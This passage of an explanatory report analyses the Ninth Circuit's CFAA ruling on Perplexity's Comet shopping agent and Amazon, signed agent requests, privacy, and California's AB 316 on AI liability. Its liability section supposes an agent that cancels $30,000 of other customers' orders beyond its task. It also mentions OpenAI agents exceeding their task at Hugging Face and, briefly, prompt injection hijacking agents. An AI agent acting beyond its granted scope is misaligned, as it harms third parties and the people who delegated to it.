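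The Act punishes "whoever" gains such access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That conclusion excludes only the software. "Whoever" could still refer to Dana or to Perplexity, because the definition the panel cited includes companies.

To choose between them, the panel used the Supreme Court's reading of "access" in *Van Buren v. United States*, where the word means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Dana's browser exchanges data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchange data only with Dana's computer. Amazon's expert had conceded that the servers made no direct requests to Amazon.com.

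Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were still Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers controlled where the browser went. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) recounts. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and it did not adopt either side's description of the product.

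Two earlier cases, both involving Facebook or its parent Meta, help show where the line falls:

| Software | What it did | What contacted the site | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company's own systems | Liable |
| BrandTotal's browser extension | Passively collected data already sent to the user | The user's browser | No access by the extension |
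| Comet's Assistant | Navigated Amazon on instructions from Perplexity's servers | The user's browser | Access probably by the user |
| An agent on its provider's servers | Navigates a site for the user | The provider's computers | Undecided |

The line is easy to apply but somewhat artificial. Dana chose the goal, and Perplexity's servers supplied the directions for reaching it. If those servers had contacted Amazon directly, Dana might not have noticed, but the legal answer could have changed.

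The panel had good reason to read the CFAA narrowly. It is also a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real doubts about such statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

If Dana is the one accessing Amazon, and Amazon forbids agents, Amazon might still claim that her access is unauthorized. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, raises this possibility. Dana would have a good reply. Under *Van Buren*, a person who is allowed to enter part of a system doesn't break the Act by entering it for an improper purpose, and Dana is allowed to enter her own account. But the panel did not decide the point.

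The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, though the reasoning is less convincing here. The state's definition of access includes causing input to a computer, and Perplexity's instructions seem to cause input to Amazon's computers. The panel replied that the statute still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes it to be accessed, and that this person was the user.

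### What remains of the case

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Because it was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it judged only how likely Amazon was to succeed on the evidence so far.

In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Enforcing those terms can be a serious remedy. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from scraping public profiles, but it later won on contract grounds, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

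Amazon's Conditions of Use bind its customers, and according to Perplexity's brief, Amazon acknowledged that Perplexity was not a party to them. Amazon could therefore close Dana's account more easily than it could sue Perplexity for breach. To sue Perplexity, it may need another legal theory, such as unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, including computers.

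On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

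At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon may now try to prove those claims, which the court has not yet decided. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly on any device, the August reasoning will not protect Perplexity on that device.

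### Agents on a provider's own servers

Many agents don't run on the user's machine. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might differ if a company's servers communicated directly with the website, or if the company had more control over its agent.

Meta's assistant, Muse, could raise this issue. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's computers contact Amazon, as Power Ventures' systems contacted Facebook.

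Meta could still point out that the user directs Muse and that, by Meta's account, Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. *Power Ventures* is also a weaker precedent on this point than it looks, because the court mostly assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. Even so, a provider that hosts its agents would be unwise to rely on the Perplexity decision.

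### Signing web requests instead of labelling them

Any program can send any user-agent string, so a scraper can pass itself off as an honest agent. The IETF's Web Bot Auth work replaces the label with a signature, using the HTTP Message Signatures method described earlier. A signed request looks roughly like this:

```
site:             shop.example
signature-agent:  https://agent-company.example
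created:          10:42
expires:          10:43
tag:              web-bot-auth
signature:        (made with the agent company's private key)
```

The agent company publishes its public keys at a standard address on its domain. The shop fetches the right key, checks the signature and confirms that the request names this shop and has not expired.

The IETF formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and companies began using draft versions before the standard was finished. That year OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, checked such signatures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced signing for agents in its hosted browser and added signature checks to its web firewall. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same work.

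The shop learns from the signature which company's key signed the request. If the company uses one key for all its agents, the signature doesn't identify the customer behind a visit. The shop also can't tell from it whether Dana asked for running shoes or authorized a purchase, or whether a malicious page has hijacked the agent.

Signing suits hosted agents better than Comet because a provider can guard a private key on its own servers, while a key built into a browser on millions of laptops would soon leak. Perplexity could give each copy of Comet a separate key, but this would let shops recognise the same copy on every visit. It could also have its servers sign each request for the browser, but this would involve Perplexity more closely in each request, which the August ruling gives it a reason to avoid.

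Even perfect signatures wouldn't have prevented this lawsuit, because Perplexity declined to send a label that Amazon could use to block the Assistant, and a signature would have made blocking more reliable. An agent that works through its user's browser and doesn't sign its requests can still look like a person.

### Who should decide whether the agent may enter

Amazon has reasonable grounds for wanting to know when an agent is using a customer's account. An agent in Dana's account can see her order history and spend her money, and if thousands of accounts show strange activity, Amazon needs to tell a faulty agent from a thief. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) also quotes Amazon's chief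 executive, Andy Jassy, complaining that agents often get prices wrong.

Amazon's commercial motives are just as plain. If shoppers send agents, Amazon could lose advertising revenue, and the agents might buy from other shops. Perplexity told the court that Amazon objected because agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon also builds competing tools, although it says the one that buys from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. These motives don't make Amazon's security concerns false, but the appeals panel found those concerns unconvincing on the evidence it had. The panel also gave little weight to Amazon's claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

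An agent might save Dana time, compare prices elsewhere or make a cluttered site usable if she has a disability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to threaten developers of helpful tools. The panel thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice". Giving websites a right to exclude every agent they dislike would also favour companies that own both a popular site and an agent.

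The delivery comparison is weaker than it first appears. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to new customers and inserts itself into the sale, while Dana already has an Amazon account and has chosen help in using it. But using her helper isn't quite like asking a friend to shop for her, because it is a product that sends screenshots of her account to another company. A workable compromise might let shops require agents to identify themselves and refuse agents that cause measurable harm, such as overloading the site or making fraudulent purchases, but not refuse them just for skipping advertisements. No court has imposed such a rule on Amazon.

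Flanagan fears that identifying agents would allow tracking across services. She accepts that sites have several reasons to want identification, from security to working out liability, but argues that each reason calls for different information and that some may not require identifying the agent at all. Amazon already knows who Dana is because she has signed in, so the tracking matters less there. It matters more if her agent uses the same key on a clinic's website, a divorce lawyer's website and a job board where she hasn't signed in.

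A shared company key avoids most of this risk. Another option is Privacy Pass, an IETF standard that lets a site check that a trusted issuer has approved a visitor without identifying the visitor. Both make it harder for the site to single out a misbehaving user, so it would have to ask the agent's provider to deal with that person.

Refusing to label agents doesn't guarantee privacy either, since the provider may see far more than any one shop. On 27 November, two users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they switched off the relevant setting. International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the alleged transfers included device and visitor identifiers that could link browsing over time. No court has ruled on the allegations.

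### Responsibility when an agent causes harm

Finding that Dana accessed Amazon under the CFAA means only that she was the one who entered its computers. It doesn't make her responsible for everything the Assistant does there, because liability for harm usually depends on who failed to take reasonable care. That could be a company that never contacted those computers.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

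Suppose invoice-agent-7 has access to a supplier's ordering portal and, while looking for an invoice, cancels $30,000 of other customers' orders. The supplier sues Dana's employer and the company that built the agent. Neither can defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to cancel anything. Similarly, OpenAI's explanation that its agents went beyond their task at Hugging Face would not, on its own, be a defence in a California lawsuit where the law applied.

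In an ordinary negligence claim, the supplier still has to prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss. The law expressly allows defendants to present other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The employer might show that it gave the agent read-only access and that the supplier's portal failed to enforce the restriction. The builder might show that the employer switched off a confirmation step. Either might show that an outsider had planted an instruction, though the supplier could reply that prompt injection is a well-known risk and that the defendant should have limited the damage it could do.

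The hardest arguments will probably concern foreseeability. A defendant cannot escape liability by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but evidence that no reasonable company could have predicted the action may still be relevant, even though both claims can describe the same event. A court would have to examine what the defendant knew about the agent's earlier mistakes, how it tested the agent and why it granted so much access. Three records from earlier sections can help show who had the chance to prevent the cancellation: a log that separates Dana's actions from the agent's, a delegation that limits the agent's scope and a record of any approval.

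Assembly Bill 316 doesn't set the standard of care for any of these parties or divide the $30,000 between them. It also doesn't cancel contracts that limit the builder's liability to the employer, so the employer could have to pay for a mistake that was mostly the builder's.
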